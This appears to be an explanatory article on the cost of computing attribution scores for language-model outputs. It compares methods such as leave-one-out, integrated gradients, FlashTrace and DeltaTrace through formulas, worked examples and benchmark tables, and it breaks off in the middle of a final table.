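# Computing many attribution scores with few model calls

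## What is being computed and how its cost is counted

An attribution score measures how much one thing contributed to a model's output. When a language model answers a question about a long article, scoring each sentence shows which ones the answer depended on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used such scores to check generated statements, cut irrelevant text from prompts and find passages that an attacker had planted to control the answer. Attribution also applies to data other than text. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) scored individual measurements in hospital records to explain a network's predictions of patient mortality.

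Attribution scores can take far more computation than the answer they explain. Many methods rerun the model for every part of the input, every word of the output, or both. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients, a widely used method, can take over ten hours to explain a single output of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of this computation is avoidable, but how much depends on the method and on how the computation is measured.

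### Sources, targets and scores

A source is whatever receives a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words as sources and mostly use sentences. Jang and colleagues use sensor readings, so their scores form a grid with one row per time step and one column per measured quantity. Sources can also be parts of the network, such as a single neuron, or examples in its training data.

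The target is the output that the scores explain, and it has to be a single number. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the class it predicted. For a language model it can be the log-probability of one generated token. A longer passage, or target span, also reduces to one number: the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, write this target as

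F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the response token at position t, y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the response tokens before it, and the sum runs over the positions in the span. Other targets are possible. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a software library for attribution, let users explain the difference in probability between two candidate words, which helps with questions such as why a translation has "he" where "she" would fit.

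Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the usual formal definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a function F with n inputs, an attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of input i to F(x) relative to a baseline x′. A contribution only makes sense in comparison with something, so the baseline is a reference input that represents absence, for example a black image or a text whose embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) are all zero. A positive score means that the input raised F(x) and a negative score means that it lowered F(x), although some methods report only the size of the effect.

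These scores measure what caused a statement, whether or not the cause is good evidence for it. If a model misreads a sentence and produces a false statement as a result, that sentence should score highly even though nothing in the context supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution and separate it from corroborative attribution, the search for text that supports a statement. Contributive scores can be tested by changing the sources, because faithful scores predict how the target will respond.

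### Forward passes, backward passes and a fixed response

A forward pass computes a model's outputs from its inputs. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token becomes a vector that passes through a stack of layers, and at every position the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Attention layers move information between positions, and a causal mask ensures that each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how the mask lets serving systems store each token's attention keys and values (the vectors through which later tokens receive information from it) in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

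The mask is useful for attribution because it prevents text added at the end of a sequence from changing anything the model computed earlier. When a finished response is appended to its prompt, the output at the last prompt token is still the distribution from which the model drew the first response token, the output at the first response token is the distribution for the second, and so on. A single forward pass over the prompt and response therefore returns the log-probability of every response token. This is called teacher forcing.

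Generating the response is much slower, because the model needs each token before it can produce the next. Generating K tokens therefore takes K runs in series (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*). Their method speeds this up using the same property of the mask. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one forward pass. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) also describes this checking step in detail.

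Attribution methods usually keep the response fixed while they alter the prompt, then compare the probability of the same words given the full prompt and the altered one. If the model wrote a new response each time, there would be no common quantity to compare. Liang and colleagues score each token after the same preceding response tokens in both cases. This limits what the scores can show, because once the response contains "Shakes", "peare" is nearly certain whatever the prompt contains. Removing a sentence about Shakespeare therefore mostly affects the probability of "Shakes".

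A backward pass starts from one number at the output and works back through the layers, computing the gradient, which is the rate at which that number would change with each earlier value, including every input embedding. One backward pass therefore gives the sensitivity of a single output number to all inputs, whereas one forward pass gives the outputs at all positions for a single version of the input. Removing sources thus takes many forward passes when there are many sources, while differentiating takes many backward passes when there are many targets.

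### Four families of methods

Sarti and colleagues sort attribution methods into gradient-based methods, perturbation-based methods (which alter the input), and internals-based methods (which read quantities such as attention weights directly from the network). Most cost questions arise with four families from the first two groups. These families can give different scores for the same function, such as min(x₁, x₂), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Its output rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from a baseline of zeros to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3.

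**Removing inputs.** The most direct approach deletes a source, runs the model again and records the change. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write this leave-one-out score as

scoreᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the response, Q the question, C the context and sᵢ the i-th source. With n sources this takes n + 1 forward passes: one with everything in place and one for each gap. Experimenters can delete the tokens outright, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, or overwrite them with a placeholder, as Liang and colleagues do, which leaves the other tokens at their original positions. The score is easy to interpret, but it goes wrong when sources overlap. Liu and colleagues warn that if a context contains the same information twice, removing one copy is unlikely to change the probability of the response, so both copies can score near zero. The opposite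 error appears with min(x₁, x₂). Setting either input to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1, and the total is twice the actual change.

**Gradient times input.** In a linear model, the contribution of an input is its coefficient times its value. For a network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

A token's embedding has many entries, so its score is the sum of the products over all of them. One forward and one backward pass score every source at once, whether there are 20 or 20,000. But a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the current input, so the score can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient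 is zero, so the score is also zero, even though x is the only input and is responsible for the entire output.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

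Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. In the example above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the exact score is 2 × ½ = 1. A sum with 50 steps gives 0.96, because 24 of the 50 points fall where the slope is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Checking this property, called completeness, takes little compute and helps show whether m is large enough. The method is also linear in the target, so the scores for a sum of two targets equal the sum of the scores for each.

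The original paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since proved uniqueness within a class of methods using other sets of axioms, one of which includes both linearity and completeness. Jang and colleagues object that points along the line can be unlike any of the model's training data, which makes the gradients there hard to trust.

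**Shapley values.** This approach comes from the theory of how to share costs or winnings among participants. Start from the baseline, restore the sources one at a time in some order, and credit each source with the change in the target when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all n! orders, or equivalently

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

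where S runs over every set of sources that leaves out i, and F(S) is the target when only the sources in S are present. For min(x₁, x₂) each input receives ½, whereas integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between those two answers as somewhat subjective. The difference in cost is much clearer. Twenty sentences have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and although those orders pass through only 2²⁰ different sets, an exact calculation still needs about a million forward passes. Sampling random orders reduces the bill to about n model runs per order, at the price of random error.

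### Model calls, sequence passes, operations and time

Papers on fast attribution methods report savings in different units, and a method that shows a hundredfold saving in one unit may show none in another. They use "cost" to mean at least four different quantities.

A model call is one run of the model on a batch, which is a group of inputs that the hardware processes together. A sequence pass is one run of the model over a single sequence. A call on a batch of 32 prompts contains 32 sequence passes, so one call can involve a small or very large amount of computation.

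Arithmetic operations measure the work itself. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate for a forward pass:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.9 × 10¹³ operations to read 1,200 tokens. The estimate leaves out the part of attention that grows with context length. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, in a model of standard proportions, that part adds roughly context length ÷ (12 × width) of the main estimate, where width is the number of entries in each token's internal vector. For a width of 4,096, this is about 2% at 1,200 tokens but 100% at around 49,000, so the estimate is poor for very long inputs. The parameter count also excludes the embedding table. *Performance Foundations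 of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate term for turning the final vectors into next-token probabilities.

Both groups estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the two together take three times as much as a forward pass alone. That ratio comes from training. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights coding model, explains that training needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Scoring the input needs only the gradients for the layer inputs, so software that skips the weight gradients saves close to a third of the total compute.

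Elapsed time depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel. Besta and colleagues distinguish work, the total number of operations, from depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. Depth sets a lower limit on time however much hardware is available. For attribution, a convenient unit of depth is the round, a set of runs that can all start together because none depends on another's result. Leave-one-out is batchable, meaning that its runs fit in one round, because all the shortened prompts can be written out beforehand. Integrated gradients is also batchable, because its points lie at fixed places on a line.

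Batching can save time without reducing computation. *SpecTr* (2023) assumes an idealised machine on which a batch of K sequences takes K times the computation of one sequence but no more time. Real processors come close to this only until they run out of spare capacity. Reducing the number of operations does not reduce time by the same proportion. Liu and colleagues calculated that reusing cached keys and values would halve the operations for leave-one-out scores, but they measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

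### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens in 20 sentences of equal length, and the response has 200 tokens. This size is realistic, since the question-answering examples that Liu and colleagues took from the HotpotQA dataset average 1,249 tokens and 41 sentences.

Scoring the sentences by removing each in turn takes 21 forward passes, one for the full prompt and one for each of the 20 shortened prompts, always with the response appended. Repeating this separately for each of the 200 response tokens takes 4,200. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 × 200 = 10,000 forward-and-backward passes if each token is handled separately. Adding the 200 log-probabilities first and differentiating the sum takes 50, and this is valid because integrated gradients is linear in the target.

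The table below gives the arithmetic for a model with 8 billion parameters. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes and, for illustration, assumes a machine that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Method | Sequence passes | Tokens processed | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, response scored whole | 21 forward | 24,200 | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4 seconds |
| Leave-one-out, token by token | 4,200 forward | 4.4 million | 7.1 × 10¹⁶ | 12 minutes |
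| Integrated gradients, summed response | 50 forward and backward | 60,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 29 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, token by token | 10,000 forward and backward | 11 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 88 minutes |

The slow version of each method takes 200 times as many passes as the fast version, but only about 183 times as many operations. The slow version handles the response token by token, and the run for an early token can stop before the rest of the response, so its average sequence is shorter.

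Published formulas can also leave out work that matters at this scale. Liu and colleagues' formula for leave-one-out counts only context tokens, which gives 19,000 tokens here instead of 24,200. They treat the question and response as negligible in length and assume that the pass over the unaltered prompt was already done during generation. Processing a 200-token response again in each of the 20 altered runs adds 4,000 tokens, and the unaltered pass adds 1,200.

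### Where savings come from

Some savings come from doing the same work in fewer calls. The 21 sequences for leave-one-out can go into one batch, which turns 21 model calls into one. The machine still performs 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the scores stay the same apart from rounding. Batching can only shorten the elapsed time, by an amount that depends on how much of the hardware was idle before.

Avoiding repeated work reduces the number of operations. The 4,200-pass version of leave-one-out runs the model on each altered prompt 200 times, although a single pass gives the log-probabilities of all 200 response tokens, so the repeats can be dropped without losing information. Cutting integrated gradients from 10,000 passes to 50 does lose information, because it gives each sentence one score for the whole response, and these scores cannot be broken down to show which sentence mattered for which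 word.

The largest reductions in computation usually require an approximation. One can test whole paragraphs before single sentences, use a gradient to estimate the effect of a removal, or compute the scores on a smaller model. Liu and colleagues used smaller models to score responses from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Leave-one-out scores from related models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with the large model's scores. By combining smaller models with paragraph-level screening and cached prefixes, they made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out.

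## One score for a whole stretch of output

In the worked example above, adding up the log-probabilities before differentiating cut integrated gradients from 10,000 passes to 50. This works because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and it applies to any method whose scores are linear in the target. Other methods can also score a whole response at once, but their scores won't equal the sum of the per-token scores.

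### Adding before differentiating

Write Fₜ for the log-probability of response token t, and suppose the response has M tokens. For any input value xᵢ,

∂(F₁ + … + F_M)/∂xᵢ = ∂F₁/∂xᵢ + … + ∂F_M/∂xᵢ

One backward pass from the summed log-probabilities therefore gives the right-hand side without computing its M terms separately. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ gives the same rule for gradient times input. The sum can also be weighted, and a weight of 1 on the tokens of a phrase and 0 on the rest gives scores for that phrase alone.

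*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on this principle. When a user clicks on a sentence in the response, the software multiplies the per-token losses by a mask of ones and zeros, differentiates the result and shades the earlier text by its scores. In one illustrative case, a model recommends a quiche to someone who cannot eat eggs. The developer uses the shading to find a worked example in the prompt that, probably because of a copying error, notes a disliked ingredient but still recommends the dish.

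The tool offers gradient times input and the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector at each input token. The norm is not linear in the target. If the gradients for two response tokens are (3, 0) and (0, 4), their lengths add up to 7, but their sum, (3, 4), has length 5. One backward pass still gives a usable score for the span, but not the sum of the per-token scores.

Integrated gradients is linear as long as every target shares the same baseline and the same path. The points along the path are then identical for all response tokens, so the sum can move inside the integral:

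IGᵢ(ΣₜFₜ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ Σₜ ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ dα = Σₜ IGᵢ(Fₜ)

The equality also holds exactly for the finite sum that software computes. It would fail if each token had a separate baseline, or if the path depended on the target's own gradient.

Relevance propagation works backward in a similar way. It starts with a quantity at the output, called relevance, and at each layer divides it among the values that produced it. If the division depends only on the forward pass, each backward step multiplies the relevance by a fixed matrix, so propagating a sum of targets gives the same result as propagating each target separately and adding the results. A rule that discarded negative relevance would break this equality, because negative relevance from one target could cancel positive relevance from another before the rule was applied.

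This matters for published comparisons of compute. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that AttnLRP, a relevance method for transformers, requires one backward pass per target token, so its compute rises with the length of the response. With fixed local rules, a single pass from the summed target would give the same total. The repeated passes are needed only for separate scores for each token.

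### What the sum leaves out

A sentence with a summed score of 4 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) may have contributed all 4 to a single name in the output or 0.02 to each of 200 tokens. Scoring each target separately takes more computation or a different method.

Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose a model writes "tea and coffee", and a sentence in the prompt says that the guests prefer tea. The sentence might raise the log-probability of "tea" by 2 and lower that of "coffee" by 2, for a total of 0. That total is correct for the response as a whole, because the sentence didn't change the response's probability, but a reader who wants to know which sentences the model used would wrongly dismiss this one. Taking the absolute value of the total doesn't help, because it is still 0.

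Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the name "row attribution" for the common practice of scoring the prompt against each chosen output token and adding the results. They object that it treats every generated token as equally important and ignores how earlier generated text shaped later text. Ignoring that influence is a serious omission for models that reason at length before answering.

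Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pilot study on one example that required a model to follow a chain of variable assignments. When they scored the context against the final answer, the model's own reasoning received about 80% of the total score, and this share rose above 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The highest-scoring tenth of prompt tokens contained 26% of the key evidence when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

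### How FlashTrace handles a span in one pass

Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace to explain long spans and to follow importance back through the reasoning. It takes the vectors from one forward pass and measures how much each source contributed to the vectors at the target positions, without using gradients. It builds on an earlier method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), which does this for one target token at a time.

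Consider a single attention head, one of several units in a layer that move information between positions. Its output at position i is a weighted sum over source positions j:

contribution of j to i = αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ = xⱼ W_V W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the source's internal vector after normalisation, and W_V and W_O are fixed weight matrices. The source vector vⱼ does not depend on the target position i, so every later position receives a multiple of the same vector.

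FlashTrace then measures how much of a target vector y a contribution z accounts for:

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

The symbol ‖y‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. If y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), then ‖y‖₁ = 4 and ‖y − z‖₁ = 2, so the proximity is 2.

Applying this formula to M targets and N sources one pair at a time takes M × N comparisons between vectors of D entries. FlashTrace adds up the target vectors first and compares each source with the total. The source's total contribution is easy to compute because vⱼ comes out of the sum:

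Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The software therefore adds the attention weights, which are single numbers, and handles each of the N source vectors once. The work per layer falls from about M × N × D operations to N × (M + D). With M = 5,000 target tokens and vectors of D = 4,096 entries, this part of the calculation takes about 2,250 times fewer operations.

FlashTrace computes similar scores for the information that bypasses attention and for the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. It normalises the scores within each layer and adds them across layers to give each context token a share of the total importance.

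Weights fit into the same formula. If target position i has weight wᵢ, the multiplier becomes Σᵢ wᵢαᵢⱼ, and the software still handles each source vector once. FlashTrace uses this to trace importance through the reasoning in repeated steps, or hops:

1. It scores the whole context against the answer. Some of the importance falls on the prompt and a fraction ρ₀ falls on the reasoning.
2. It makes the reasoning the new target, weighting each reasoning token by the score it has just received, and scores the context again.
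3. It multiplies the new prompt scores by ρ₀ and adds them to the first set. Any later hop follows the same pattern, with a further factor for the share that was still on the reasoning.

For example, suppose the first pass assigns 10% of the importance to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the next pass divides that 90%, assigning 40% of it to the prompt and 60% to the reasoning. The prompt then has 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46% of the importance. The other 54% is still on the reasoning, and a second hop would move some of it back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues used one hop in their main experiments.

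The proximity score is not linear, so FlashTrace does not return the total of the per-token IFR scores. For example, one source might supply all of the target vector (1, 0) and another all of the target vector (−1, 0). When the targets are scored separately, each source gets 1, because removing its contribution shrinks its target from size 1 to size 0. The summed target is (0, 0), and removing either contribution increases its size from 0 to 1, so both sources get max(0, 0 − 1) = 0.

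Cancellation can therefore do more damage in FlashTrace than in a gradient method. One source's contribution can wipe out another source's score, whereas a gradient score disappears only if the source's own effects on different tokens cancel. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that positions with opposing meanings could partly cancel, but report seeing no harm to their results.

### How much of the speedup depends on the baseline

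FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain 5,000 target tokens, while IFR took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report this as a speedup of more than 130 times over the fastest existing method they tested. The prompt in this test had only 100 tokens, so target tokens made up nearly all of the sequence.

They also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive token-level rollout, which applies IFR to every reasoning token separately at each hop. They measured accuracy with a deletion test, which replaces the highest-scoring prompt tokens first, 5% at a time, and tracks the probability of the original response. The RISE score is the area under this probability curve. A lower score is better because replacing tokens the model relied on should make the probability fall early. On 100 examples from MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace was about 16 times faster than the rollout, taking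 0.72 seconds against 11.2. Its RISE score was about 10% worse, at 0.128 against 0.116.

The 130-fold figure is a fair comparison with IFR, because IFR's score is nonlinear and the targets can't be added exactly before scoring. But according to the appendix, Pan and colleagues ran all their baselines by scoring each output token separately and then averaging the results. Integrated gradients doesn't need these separate runs. The average is the sum divided by the number of tokens, so one run on the summed log-probability would rank the sources identically. The leave-one-out baseline doesn't need a loop over targets either.

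Pan and colleagues give a figure of ten hours for integrated gradients on 5,000 tokens, or about 7 seconds per token. Explaining the sum would take one such computation on the full sequence. That might take two or three times as long as the average, because many of the separate runs could stop early, but the total would still be around 15 to 20 seconds, close to FlashTrace's own time.

FlashTrace probably has no large speed advantage over a backward method that uses a summed target, and the available measurements support this. In a later test by Pan and colleagues, AttnLRP took 1.19 seconds on contexts of 2,048 tokens and 2.63 seconds on contexts of 4,096, while FlashTrace took 3.58 and 9.12 seconds. FlashTrace was also only about 1.4 times faster than IFR in that test, which suggests that the target spans were short and the loop over them took little time.

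Memory may still limit scoring a whole stretch of output at once. Backward passes usually store many intermediate values, and integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of the long-context samples. FlashTrace can recompute attention weights one layer at a time instead of storing them. In one test, this cut peak memory from 35 to 13 GiB but made the run 42% slower.

FlashTrace's scores were much more faithful than AttnLRP's, with a RISE of 0.036 against 0.383 at 2,048 tokens (lower is better). Part of that gap may come from the choice of target, because the baselines explained only the answer, while the deletion test measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. A summed target could have covered both with almost no extra computation. But the mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because FlashTrace without any hops also starts from the answer alone, and it still scored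 0.127 on MoreHopQA.

### DeltaTrace and secant slopes

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, takes the summed log-probability of the response as its target. It compares the original prompt with a reference in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces every source token. It then divides the measured difference in log-probability, ΔF, among the sources.

Ordinary backpropagation uses tangent slopes, which describe how a function changes near one point. DeltaTrace uses secant slopes, which are the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), on which gradient times input failed earlier, shows the difference. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2. The tangent slope at x = 2 is 0, but the secant slope is ½, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1.

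An operation with two changing inputs needs a rule for sharing the credit. Suppose a product ab goes from 1 × 2 = 2 to 3 × 4 = 12. DeltaTrace multiplies each input's change by the average of the other input over the two runs. The change in a receives 2 × 3 = 6 and the change in b receives 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the full change of 10. Attention has the same structure, because its output is the product of a matrix of attention weights P and a matrix of source vectors V:

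ΔPV = P̄ × ΔV + ΔP × V̄

where ΔPV is the change in the product and a bar marks the average of the two runs. This lets DeltaTrace credit a token that changed where the model's attention went, as well as a token that supplied information. Liang and colleagues derive similar rules for normalisation, for the softmax function that produces attention weights, and for models that replace part of their attention with a recurrent memory.

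The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass starts with a slope of 1 at the target and multiplies by local secant slopes where backpropagation would multiply by derivatives. At the input, each entry of a token's embedding has a slope, which is multiplied by the change in that entry, and the token's score is the sum of these products. The scores sum to ΔF up to rounding error, whereas integrated gradients only approaches that total as the number of steps grows.

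Individual scores can be wrong even when their total is exact. Splitting the joint effect of two inputs equally is a convention, and a different split would give different scores with the same sum. The slopes depend only on the two runs, so the method is linear in the target. As with other summed scores, a source that supports one part of the response and opposes another can therefore score near zero.

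Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. On the Qwen3-8B model, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 tasks. It did worse than FlashTrace on the three tasks where the model must look up several keys in a long text.

| Task (Qwen3-8B) | FlashTrace RISE | DeltaTrace RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 |
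| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA (multi-step questions) | 0.128 | 0.070 |

The weakness also appeared on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, where DeltaTrace lost to FlashTrace on the same three tasks and on the longest variable-tracking task. Yet DeltaTrace was better at finding the sentences that contained the requested information on all of the lookup tasks. With two keys, its top 10% of tokens included 67% of that evidence, compared with 46% for FlashTrace. A method can therefore find more of the relevant passages and still be worse at ranking tokens by their effect on the response.

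The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace's design. It replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that DeltaTrace uses in its reference, and it measures the probability of the full response that DeltaTrace explains. FlashTrace works from internal vectors and does not use that reference. Some of DeltaTrace's lead may come from this match, so a test with a different replacement would be useful.

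The two methods are nearly equal in speed. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds with a peak memory of 18.8 GB, and one-hop FlashTrace took 12.16 seconds with a peak of 21.5 GB. This is the most direct evidence that a backward method with a summed target can be about as fast as FlashTrace.

### Evidence that travels through the reasoning

Explaining an answer through its reasoning is harder than explaining the whole response at once, because a clue in the prompt may affect an early step, which affects a later step, which determines the answer. Yuan and colleagues object that FlashTrace follows only a few hops and misses evidence that affects the answer through longer routes or through many weak ones.

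Walker and Ewetz had already proposed a way to include every route. Their framework, CAGE, scores each generated token or sentence against everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each row adds up to 1. If A is the resulting table, A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate step, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. Because influence only runs forward in the text, the series ends, and its total has a closed form:

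A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A small example shows why indirect routes matter. Suppose an answer draws 5% of its influence from sentence 1 of the prompt, 15% from sentence 2 and 80% from a reasoning step, and that this step drew 80% from sentence 1 and 20% from sentence 2. Judged by direct influence, sentence 2 is three times as important. With the indirect route included, sentence 1 has 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 69% and sentence 2 has 31%.

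CAGE improved on row attribution in all 80 deletion comparisons in Walker and Ewetz's main tables, which cover three datasets and five ways of computing the basic scores. The average gain was 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the third. Walker and Ewetz also added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether the scores were spread evenly over the sentences that mattered. CAGE won 17 of those 20 comparisons, and the three it lost all involved integrated gradients.

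CAGE takes more computation than a summed target because it needs a separate row of scores for every generated unit. Walker and Ewetz reduce this computation by scoring sentences instead of tokens. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rows, so it is not linear in the target, even when the basic scores are. Walker and Ewetz defend this step by arguing that signed scores produce unstable totals and cancel as they pass through the graph, but it means that CAGE cannot show when a source counted against the answer.

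Yuan and colleagues apply a similar sum over routes in VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. In one example, the critical detail was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th out of 176 image patches, following the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding all routes raised it to 2nd. More generally, the share of an answer's credit that reached the image rose from 0.7% with direct links only to 1.6% with routes of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all routes. A larger share is not necessarily more accurate, but VTRACE's score on the deletion test also improved, from 0.273 without the routes to 0.187 with all of them.

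The evidence from text is less clear. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops on MoreHopQA, the RISE score went from 0.127 with no hops to 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. They describe the first hop as a significant improvement, but by these figures it barely affected the ranking, and the extra hops made it slightly worse. FlashTrace merges all the reasoning into one weighted vector at each hop, which may mix routes that VTRACE and CAGE keep separate. The tasks also differ, since an image detail may have to pass through several words of description before it can affect an answer.

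VTRACE avoids most of the computation that separate rows require by using a simpler measure of contribution, the dot product between a source's vector and the change that attention makes at the receiving position. Graphics processors can compute these dot products for all pairs of tokens as one large matrix multiplication. FlashTrace's proximity score does not reduce to a matrix product because it uses absolute values. VTRACE's table of pairs can be reused for any target. Yuan and colleagues measured a median time of 0.24 seconds to explain one span and 0.26 seconds to explain every generated token.

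## Separate scores for every output position

Separate scores for every output position form a table with one row for each source and one column for each target. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and wrote *zijn* (his) for "her". In the column for *zijn*, the English word "teacher" scored 0.03, while *leraar*, the word for a male teacher that the model had already written, scored 0.13. The wrong pronoun therefore seems to come more from *leraar* than from "teacher", which a total for the whole sentence would have hidden.

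These tables can be very large. In the running example, 20 sentences and 200 response tokens give 4,000 entries, or 200,000 if each of the 1,000 prompt tokens is a source. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) studies a model that predicts circulatory failure at every five-minute step of a week in intensive care. With 231 measurements at each of 2,016 steps, the model has 465,696 sources and 2,016 targets, so a full table has about 939 million entries. Nearly half of them are zero, because a causal mask prevents later measurements from affecting earlier predictions. Computing the rest one at a time would be impractical, but each run of a model returns a whole row or column.

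### Rows and columns

Take two outputs that depend on the same two inputs, F₁ = x₁x₂ and F₂ = x₁ + 3x₂, and suppose that x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. Their derivatives are:

| | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 3 |

Such a table of derivatives is usually called a Jacobian, although textbooks put outputs in the rows and inputs in the columns.

A backward pass, or reverse-mode differentiation, fills a column, such as the 5 and 2 for F₁.

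Forward-mode differentiation fills a row by running in the same direction as the ordinary computation and carrying a rate of change along with each value. For the first row, x₁ has a rate of 1 and x₂ has a rate of 0. The rate of F₁ is then 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5 by the product rule, and the rate of F₂ is 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. A single pass computes how every output responds to one direction of change in the input.

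An ordinary forward pass with a source removed also fills a row, but with measured changes instead of derivatives. With teacher forcing, these changes are the source's leave-one-out scores for all the response tokens.

According to the ICLR Blogposts' *An Illustrated Guide to Automatic Sparse Differentiation*, a forward-mode pass and a backward pass each take about as much computation as evaluating the function once, not counting weight gradients in the backward pass. Forward mode needs less memory than a backward pass because it doesn't have to store the intermediate values.

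Forward mode suits gradient times input well. The score of token i for target t is the sum of xᵢₖ × ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢₖ over the entries k of its embedding, which is the rate at which Fₜ changes when the input moves in the direction of that embedding. If the direction contains the embeddings of a sentence's tokens and zeros everywhere else, one forward-mode pass gives the sentence's exact score for all 200 response tokens. The same method works at each point on the path of integrated gradients, with the difference from the baseline as the direction. It doesn't work for the gradient norm, which needs the derivative for each embedding entry separately.

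### Choosing between them

Filling a table of derivatives for n sources and M targets takes n forward-mode passes or M backward passes, so forward mode needs fewer passes when there are fewer sources than targets. *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more*, a tutorial for the neural-network library PyTorch, timed both modes on a single layer. With 32 inputs and 2,048 outputs, forward mode took 0.72 milliseconds and reverse mode took 8.44. With the sizes swapped, forward mode took 6.97 milliseconds and reverse mode took 0.47. The faster mode needed 64 times fewer passes but was only 12 to 15 times faster, because the library processes many passes together.

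For the running example, the numbers of passes are:

| Method | 20 sentences, 200 targets | 1,000 tokens, 200 targets |
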